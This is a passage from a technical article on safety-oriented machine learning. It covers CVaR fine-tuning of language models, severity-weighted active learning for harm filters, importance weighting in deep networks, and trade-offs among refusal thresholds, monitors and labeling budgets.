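They demonstrated this with a maze. The agent loses one point per step and gains ten at the goal. The shortest route crosses a square with a highly variable reward, while a longer route avoids it. An untrained agent often wanders until the time limit, so its worst attempts tend to have equal returns. With plain CVaR training, the agent never learned a reasonable route. Luo and Delage added a second update that uses every attempt and is based on the individual quantiles in the tail. The agent then quickly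 learned to take the safe route.

The same problem could affect language models with yes-or-no rewards. Suppose a checker scores safe answers 1 and unsafe answers 0, and the tail is the worst 10% of answers. If 30% of answers are unsafe, every answer in the tail has a reward of 0 and there is no update. If only 5% are unsafe, the reward at the edge of the tail is 1, so the rarer failure does produce an update once it appears.

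### CVaR for language models

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied CVaR to two older models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They started with models already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. At first, they trained on every output in each batch so that the model could learn from successes. They then gradually dropped the highest-reward outputs until only a chosen fraction with the lowest rewards remained.

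In one task, the model had to continue a movie review in a positive tone. For the most negative openings, GPT-2's continuations averaged a sentiment score of −1.16 with ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 with the risk-averse version, where higher is better. Scores also improved in two toxicity tests. Perplexity on a fixed set of positive reviews rose from 44.3 to 47.4, which means the model predicted those reviews less well. The GPT-J results changed in the same direction but came from a single training run.

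These scores measure average behavior on difficult prompts, not the worst answers to each prompt. The tails were also not very narrow, as Chaudhary and colleagues tried fractions from 20 to 40% when they varied the settings. In one published example of what the reward encouraged, the risk-averse model continued an opening that called a film awful and its plot stupid by calling the acting fantastic.

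Each of these models was trained for one fixed tail. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a developer can choose the level of caution after training. They define the tail for each prompt over the answers the model might give, and a small network predicts the threshold. They train with five values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and test with values in between.

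The table shows results for a model with 70 million parameters. The harmlessness scores come from a separate model that rates harm, and the sentiment scores are probabilities that a movie review is positive. Higher is better in every column:

| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
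| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each tail | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model, which had about 1% more parameters, nearly matched models trained specifically for each tail. Training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training, raised the overall sentiment score but made the worst fifth of the reviews more negative than before fine-tuning. The sentiment scores varied a lot between training runs, by about 0.25, so this reversal is only suggestive. The harmlessness scores varied less, and training on the narrow tail improved them more in both columns.

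A language model not used in training judged the answers and broadly confirmed the ranking. On harmlessness with a 20% tail, it rated the specially trained model's answers above the adjustable model's 56% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a general rule for choosing $\alpha$. They note that typical values in energy planning range from 0.01 to 0.1.

Even a 10% tail gives little weight to a very rare failure. An answer that a model gives once in 10,000 tries makes up a thousandth of the worst 10%, so CVaR raises its weight only tenfold. If that answer does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, its score has to make up the remaining difference.

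### The tail contains whatever the loss ranks as worst

The severe case in the opening example stood out because its loss was already 1,000, but prediction losses don't measure severity. Suppose 10,000 labeled requests include one disguised request for a poison. A filter gives it a 1% probability of being harmful, so its log loss is 4.6. Another 100 requests are harmless but mislabeled, and the filter gives each wrong label a probability of 0.1%, so each has a log loss of 6.9.

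The mislabeled requests now fill the worst 1%. The request for a poison gets no weight, whereas ordinary training would give it a weight of one in 10,000. Training on CVaR can therefore neglect a severe failure more than training on the average loss does. Narrowing the tail would not help, and a better sampler would only find the mislabeled requests sooner. Loss-based selection of fine-tuning data favors wrong labels for the same reason.

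Even with correct labels, examples that a model can't learn, like the collective outliers in visual question answering, would stay in the tail whether or not mistakes on them hurt anyone.

The scores used for language models come closer to measuring harm, but they can also understate differences in severity. In one of Liu and colleagues' toxicity tests, the score was the probability that a text was toxic, which can't exceed 1 however harmful the text is.

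## Building severity into the selection rule

A developer who has better estimates of harm than a toxicity score can use them earlier, when choosing which examples to label. The standard rule in decision theory, based on the value of information, is to label the example that should reduce expected harm the most.

### The value of a label

Let $x_*$ be an input that will arise in use, $y_*$ its true label, and $a$ the model's prediction or decision. The harm of a mistake is the ordinary loss $\ell$ times a severity weight $s$. If the model makes the best possible use of the labeled data $D$, expected harm is

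$$J(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\left[\min_a\, \mathbb{E}_{y_*}\left[s(x_*, y_*)\,\ell(y_*, a) \mid x_*, D\right]\right]$$

The value of labeling a pool example $x$ is the expected drop in $J$, averaged over the labels $y$ that the model thinks possible:

$$V(x) = J(D) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[J(D \cup \{(x, y)\})\right]$$

Suppose every severity is 1 and $\ell$ is log loss. The best prediction is then the model's own probability for each label, the inner minimum is the predictive entropy, and $V(x)$ is the average information that $y$ provides about $y_*$. This is the predictive score of Bickford Smith and colleagues. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, prove the equivalence for a set of validation inputs. So an ordinary information score maximizes the value of information if equal errors do equal harm.

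If severity varies between inputs but not between labels, it becomes a weight on the same quantity:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\left[s(x_*)\, I(y;\, y_* \mid x, x_*)\right]$$

A developer whose program already computes the predictive score can account for severity without changing the formula, by drawing the validation inputs in proportion to frequency times severity. In the three-group pool, half of these inputs would then come from group C instead of one in 1,000.

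Severity can also depend on the label, because missing a request for a poison does more harm than blocking a chemistry question. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, derive the score for this case. With log loss, the inner minimum becomes

$$\bar{s}\, H[p_s], \qquad p_s(y) \propto s(y)\, p(y)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average severity under the model's probabilities. They prove a similar result for a broad family of losses that includes squared error. Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. For a prompt with a 0.1% predicted probability of being harmful, $p_s$ gives "harmful" about 50%, and the minimum rises from 0.011 bits to 2 bits.

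Many filters only decide whether to block a prompt. If $p$ is the probability that the prompt is harmful, letting it through costs $ps$ on average and blocking it costs $1-p$. The better decision costs $\min(ps,\, 1-p)$, and this is also the most harm that knowing the label could prevent on that prompt:

| Predicted probability of harm | Predictive entropy | Preventable harm, $s = 1$ | Preventable harm, $s = 1{,}000$ |
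|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 bits | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

With a severity weight $s$, the most valuable prompt to label has a predicted probability of $1/(1+s)$, or about 0.1%, instead of 50%. This amounts to uncertainty sampling around a different threshold. But the weight doesn't correct confident errors. If 10% of the prompts in the last row are actually harmful, the preventable harm is 0.9, not 0.01.

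The two kinds of score also differ when a label can't change any decision, because such a label may still carry information but has no value. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues, 2021) therefore chooses the labels that reveal most about which decision is best. But its criterion still measures information, so a close choice between two harmless options can score as high as one where the wrong option kills somebody.

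### Experiments with unequal costs

In *Selective Supervision*, Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007) subtract the cost of a label from the misclassification cost it should save. Both are in the same currency, so a developer can stop labeling when no label should save more than it costs. In an illustration with two curved clusters of points, errors on one class cost ten times as much as errors on the other. The most valuable points to label were then those near the boundary that probably belonged to the class with the more expensive errors.

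Kapoor and colleagues' main experiment used 207 voicemails. Each error cost $10, and labeling cost one cent per second of audio. After 20 labels, the total cost of deciding whether a caller was personally close to the recipient was $519 with their method, compared with $635 with random selection. For deciding whether a message was urgent, accuracy was 53% with either method. They suspect that their features didn't separate urgent messages well. Because every error cost the same, the experiment didn't test how the method handles errors of different severity.

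*Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm for problems where the cost of each possible answer varies by example. The algorithm keeps all the cost predictors that fit past data well, which gives a range of plausible costs for each answer. It queries an answer's true cost only if the range is wide and the answer could still have the lowest cost. On news articles with a hierarchy of topics, where an answer can be partly right, it achieved a lower test cost than labeling everything, with a sixteenth of the queries. In the worst case, the theory guarantees little improvement over labeling everything.

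The algorithm needs costs between 0 and 1, which is a problem when severities differ greatly. After $i$ examples, it queries a cost only if its range of possible values is wider than $1/\sqrt{i}$. If a lethal answer costs 1 and an ordinary mistake costs 0.001, the algorithm wouldn't query a range as narrow as the cost of an ordinary mistake until it had seen about a million examples.

Huang and colleagues tested their score on a curve with peaks and troughs, where the weight on an error grew exponentially with the height of the curve. Each method chose 25 points:

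| Selection rule | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 343 |
| Ordinary variance reduction | 0.34 | 107 |
| Weighted variance reduction | 1.59 | 72 |

Weighting cut the weighted error by a third, but left the ordinary error higher than random selection did. Another experiment tested classifiers on three datasets, giving two classes in each a weight of 50 and the others a weight of 1. Selecting by the weighted score picked more examples from the heavily weighted classes and reduced the weighted loss. The results show that selection can follow stated priorities, but not that it can find rare examples, because the test sets contained equal numbers from every class.

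### Five designs

The simplest design multiplies an existing score $S(x)$ by a severity estimate $\hat{s}(x)$. This can allocate labels very badly if the score ignores frequency. In the three-group pool, multiplying the log-determinant gain by severity puts all 30 labels in C, because even C's thirtieth label scores higher than the first label in either other group. Expected harm is then 1.03, almost as high as with random sampling. Multiplying by frequency as well splits the labels 14, 1 and 15 across the three groups and lowers expected harm to 0.17.

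Putting the severity inside the information matrix doesn't work either. The score is then

$$\log(1+n_A) + \log(1+n_B) + \log(1+1{,}000\,n_C)$$

and the best split is still 10, 10 and 10. The determinant is a product, and scaling up one factor hardly affects which split makes the product largest.

Fairstein, Karnin and colleagues (2024), in *Class Balancing for Efficient Active Learning in Imbalanced Datasets*, tested a multiplier for rarity rather than severity. It gave an example more weight when fewer others in the pool had a similar predicted probability of belonging to the rare class. When the rare class made up one example in 50, the multiplier raised its share of the selected texts from 6% to 21%, averaged over four selection methods, and the classifiers improved. At one in 1,000, the share rose from 1% to 5%, but the classifiers ranked texts less accurately than without the multiplier.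 The researchers suspect the extra examples were too similar to each other.

Quotas avoid a contest between scores. The developer sorts the pool into severity tiers, reserves part of the budget for each, and selects within a tier at random or by an ordinary score. In the three-group pool, the quotas that minimize expected harm make $1+n$ roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\text{frequency} \times \text{severity}}$$

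This design requires knowing an example's tier before labeling it, and a dangerous prompt in the wrong tier gets no benefit. *ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses quotas to choose training recordings for a model that predicts what a robot's cameras will see. A small network estimates where the predictions are unreliable. Harder tasks get larger quotas, and the program picks recordings at random within each task. The paper also defines a tail score, the average over the least reliable patches of the predicted video. But these scores measure prediction error, so a misplaced cup counts as much as an equally large error in the position of somebody's hand.

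A third design keeps an ordinary objective but limits tail loss. If $G$ is the usual measure of learning, the developer chooses the set $C$ that solves

$$\max_C\; G(C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{harm}) \le \tau$$

A program could measure harm on labeled validation data after each round and shift the budget toward the tail as long as harm exceeds the limit $\tau$. An organization may find it easier to agree on this limit than on an exact trade-off between severe and ordinary failures. However, the limit never takes effect if the validation data contain no examples of the severe failure.

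Directed search, in which people or programs look for severe failures, can help when no score picks out the dangerous prompts. The developer rewards each find by its severity as well as by the size of the model's error. Suppose selection can't find group C, but people can, and the model can learn C separately. If each find costs as much as two labels, the best split of the budget is eight finds, 11 labels for A and 3 for B, which reduces expected harm from 1.05 to 0.21. If each find costs as much as eight labels, two finds still reduce it to 0.43. The searchers need some idea of what to look for, and their finds don't show how common a failure is.

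The fifth design reserves a random share $\varepsilon$ of the budget:

$$q(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\, q_{\text{score}}(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}$$

where $N$ is the size of the pool and $q_{\text{score}}$ the probability that the main rule selects $x$. This design requires no severity estimates. It keeps estimates of frequency and average loss honest, because every example has a known chance of selection and no inverse weight exceeds $1/\varepsilon$. In the three-group pool the random share would probably cost nothing, since three random labels would usually fall in A, which needs 13 anyway.

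A random share gives little information about very rare failures. If 1,000 random labels reveal no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At a severity of 1,000, that would average 3 units of harm per use. Choosing the size of the share is also hard. Fairstein and colleagues say the right balance is still an open problem for one earlier method, which mixes uncertain examples with random or unusual ones. Methods that learn the balance during labeling ran for at least 55 rounds, while Fairstein and colleagues wanted a method that works in about five.

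### A severity of 1,000 estimated as 10

Suppose the developer believes C's severity is 10 when it is really 1,000. The table compares the resulting splits, with expected harm always calculated from the true severity. In the third and fourth rows, the developer uses the remaining labels to minimize average squared error.

| Rule | Labels (A, B, C), correct severity | Expected harm | Labels (A, B, C), estimate of 10 | Expected harm |
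|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 13, 4, 13 | 0.16 | 22, 7, 1 | 0.55 |
| Log-determinant gain times severity | 0, 0, 30 | 1.03 | 2, 2, 26 | 0.37 |
| Ten labels reserved for severities of at least 100 | 16, 4, 10 | 0.16 | 23, 7, 0 | 1.05 |
| Average harm in the worst 0.1% limited to 100 | 16, 5, 9 | 0.17 | 23, 7, 0 | 1.05 |
| Log-determinant without severity | 10, 10, 10 | 0.18 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.18 |

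With value of information, C's share falls from 13 labels to one, and expected harm is about 3.5 times the minimum. Harm rises no further because the best number of labels grows only with the square root of severity. With a severity estimate of 100, C would get six labels and expected harm would be 0.20. Overestimating severity also increases expected harm. At an estimate of 100,000, A gets two labels, B gets none, and expected harm is 0.43.

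The quota and the tail limit work well when the severity estimate is correct, but they allocate nothing to C when it is wrong, because the wrong estimate falls below a cutoff. Multiplying the log-determinant gain by severity works better with the wrong estimate, but only because that rule gives severity too much influence.

Ignoring severity works better than every rule that uses the wrong severity estimate, but this result depends on C being one of only three directions. With hundreds of harmless directions, even a poor severity estimate could be a large improvement over coverage.

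### Where severity estimates come from

Research on selection mostly takes severity as given. Huang and colleagues devote one paragraph to choosing the weights, which they say can come from domain knowledge, an explicit cost model or users' preferences. A toxicologist can use domain knowledge to estimate how many people a given answer might poison, but deciding how many needless refusals would be as bad as one poisoning is a value judgment. People who label one text at a time are poorly placed to make that judgment.

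The severities have to be proportional to harm. Doubling all of them doubles every $V(x)$ and leaves the ranking unchanged, so their absolute size matters only for deciding when to stop labeling, as in Kapoor and colleagues' method.

A selection rule also has to estimate severity before anyone has labeled the example. A person or a language model could rate the worst plausible consequence of a wrong answer to each prompt. This rating should leave out how likely the model being trained is to fail, because the selection score already covers that. A harmful prompt gets little weight if the language model rates it as harmless, a weakness that automatic ratings share with the likelihood weights of Blanchard and Sapsis.

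When a rater is unsure, the developer should use the average severity, not the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that C's severity is 10 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000. The average is 109, which would give C six labels instead of one. This is another reason to ask raters for a range, similar to the ranges of cost that Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm uses.

Harms that nobody has named are even harder to account for, because $J(D)$ sums harm only over listed outcomes. A label that reveals an unlisted harm therefore has no calculated value. A developer can give unclassified inputs a default severity above zero, perhaps the average for harms that earlier searches uncovered. The developer should probably also select some examples without regard to severity, for example with a coverage rule or at random, because the default doesn't distinguish dangerous unclassified inputs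 from harmless ones. When a new harm turns up, the developer can rate its severity and recompute the scores for the whole pool.

### Weights can fade in large networks

Some severity weights may have no lasting effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other in the loss. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them.

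When a small model can't fit every training example, the weights on the examples determine how it trades errors on some against errors on others. A large network can fit them all, so it doesn't have to make that trade. For linear models on data that a straight boundary can separate, earlier theory shows that long training with log loss leads to the boundary with the widest margin on both sides. The position of that boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Repeating an example is equivalent to giving it a larger weight, so that doesn't move the boundary either.

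This objection applies much more to weights on the loss than to selection. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples from one class, the networks' predictions shifted toward the other class, and reweighting the loss did not correct the shift. Thirteen different prompts from C should therefore have a more lasting effect than one prompt with a weight of 13.

Stopping training early also preserves the effect of the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal analysis of why that effect fades. To study what the weights do before then, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two kinds and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare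 ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70.

In a simplified mathematical model, the delay in learning rare classes grows with the square root of the imbalance. A class 1,000 times rarer than the others would take about 32 times as long to learn. Weighting each class in proportion to one over the square root of its frequency removes most of the delay, but training eventually reaches the same solution with or without the weights.

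Other remedies change the training method. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) describes losses that require a wider margin for some classes and that work where plain weights fail. The paper itself studies weights for retraining only a network's last layer, when that layer is too small to fit every example. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also covers methods that learn the weights during training.

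Fine-tuning may be too short for the effect of the weights to fade. Byrd and Lipton note that developers typically fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes, whereas the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. But weights can be unreliable in fine-tuning for other reasons. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to decline unanswerable questions. They estimated how a slight change in each fine-tuning example's weight would affect this behavior, then selected the 2.5% of examples with the largest estimated effect. Deleting these examples or doubling their weights had weak and inconsistent effects, and other weights worked no better.

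Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the behavior much more, in whichever direction the researchers intended. It also worked better than rewriting randomly chosen examples. The researchers found the same contrast for refusals of unsafe requests. After finding the examples that bear on a severe failure, a developer may gain more by improving the responses than by raising the examples' weights.

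### Refusals, thresholds and monitors

Weighting severe failures heavily can make a model refuse too much. With a severity of 1,000, the best filter blocks every prompt with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Near that threshold, it blocks about 1,000 harmless prompts for each harmful one. If this seems excessive, the developer has probably set the penalty for a needless refusal too low. Raising it from 1 to 10 moves the threshold to about 1%.

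A developer can also count severity twice by accident. Training on the weighted loss, if it works as intended, turns a true probability of 0.1% into a prediction of about 50%. If the developer also lowers the threshold to 0.1%, the filter blocks every prompt with a true probability above about one in a million. Huang and colleagues put the weight in the selection score and leave the training loss unweighted, partly because a weighted loss would distort the model's predictions of the labels it will receive. The developer can then account for severity when setting the filter's threshold.

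The selection rule must also cover common failures. Including frequency in the score prevents the extreme split of 0, 0 and 30, and a minimum quota for ordinary examples also guards against overestimated severities.

More training data isn't always the best response to a severe failure. In the three-group pool, doubling C's labels from 13 to 26 would cut its expected harm from 0.071 to 0.037. A monitor that stops 90% of the harm from C's failures would cut that expected harm to 0.007 without any new labels. It would also reduce C's severity for selection purposes from 1,000 to 100. The best split of labels across the three groups would then be 19, 5 and 6, and total expected harm would fall from 0.16 to 0.08.

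This calculation assumes that the monitor stops the same share of every kind of failure in C. If the model and the monitor both misclassify coded requests as chemistry homework, the severity of those requests remains 1,000. Lowering it to 100 would take labels away from failures that nothing else catches.
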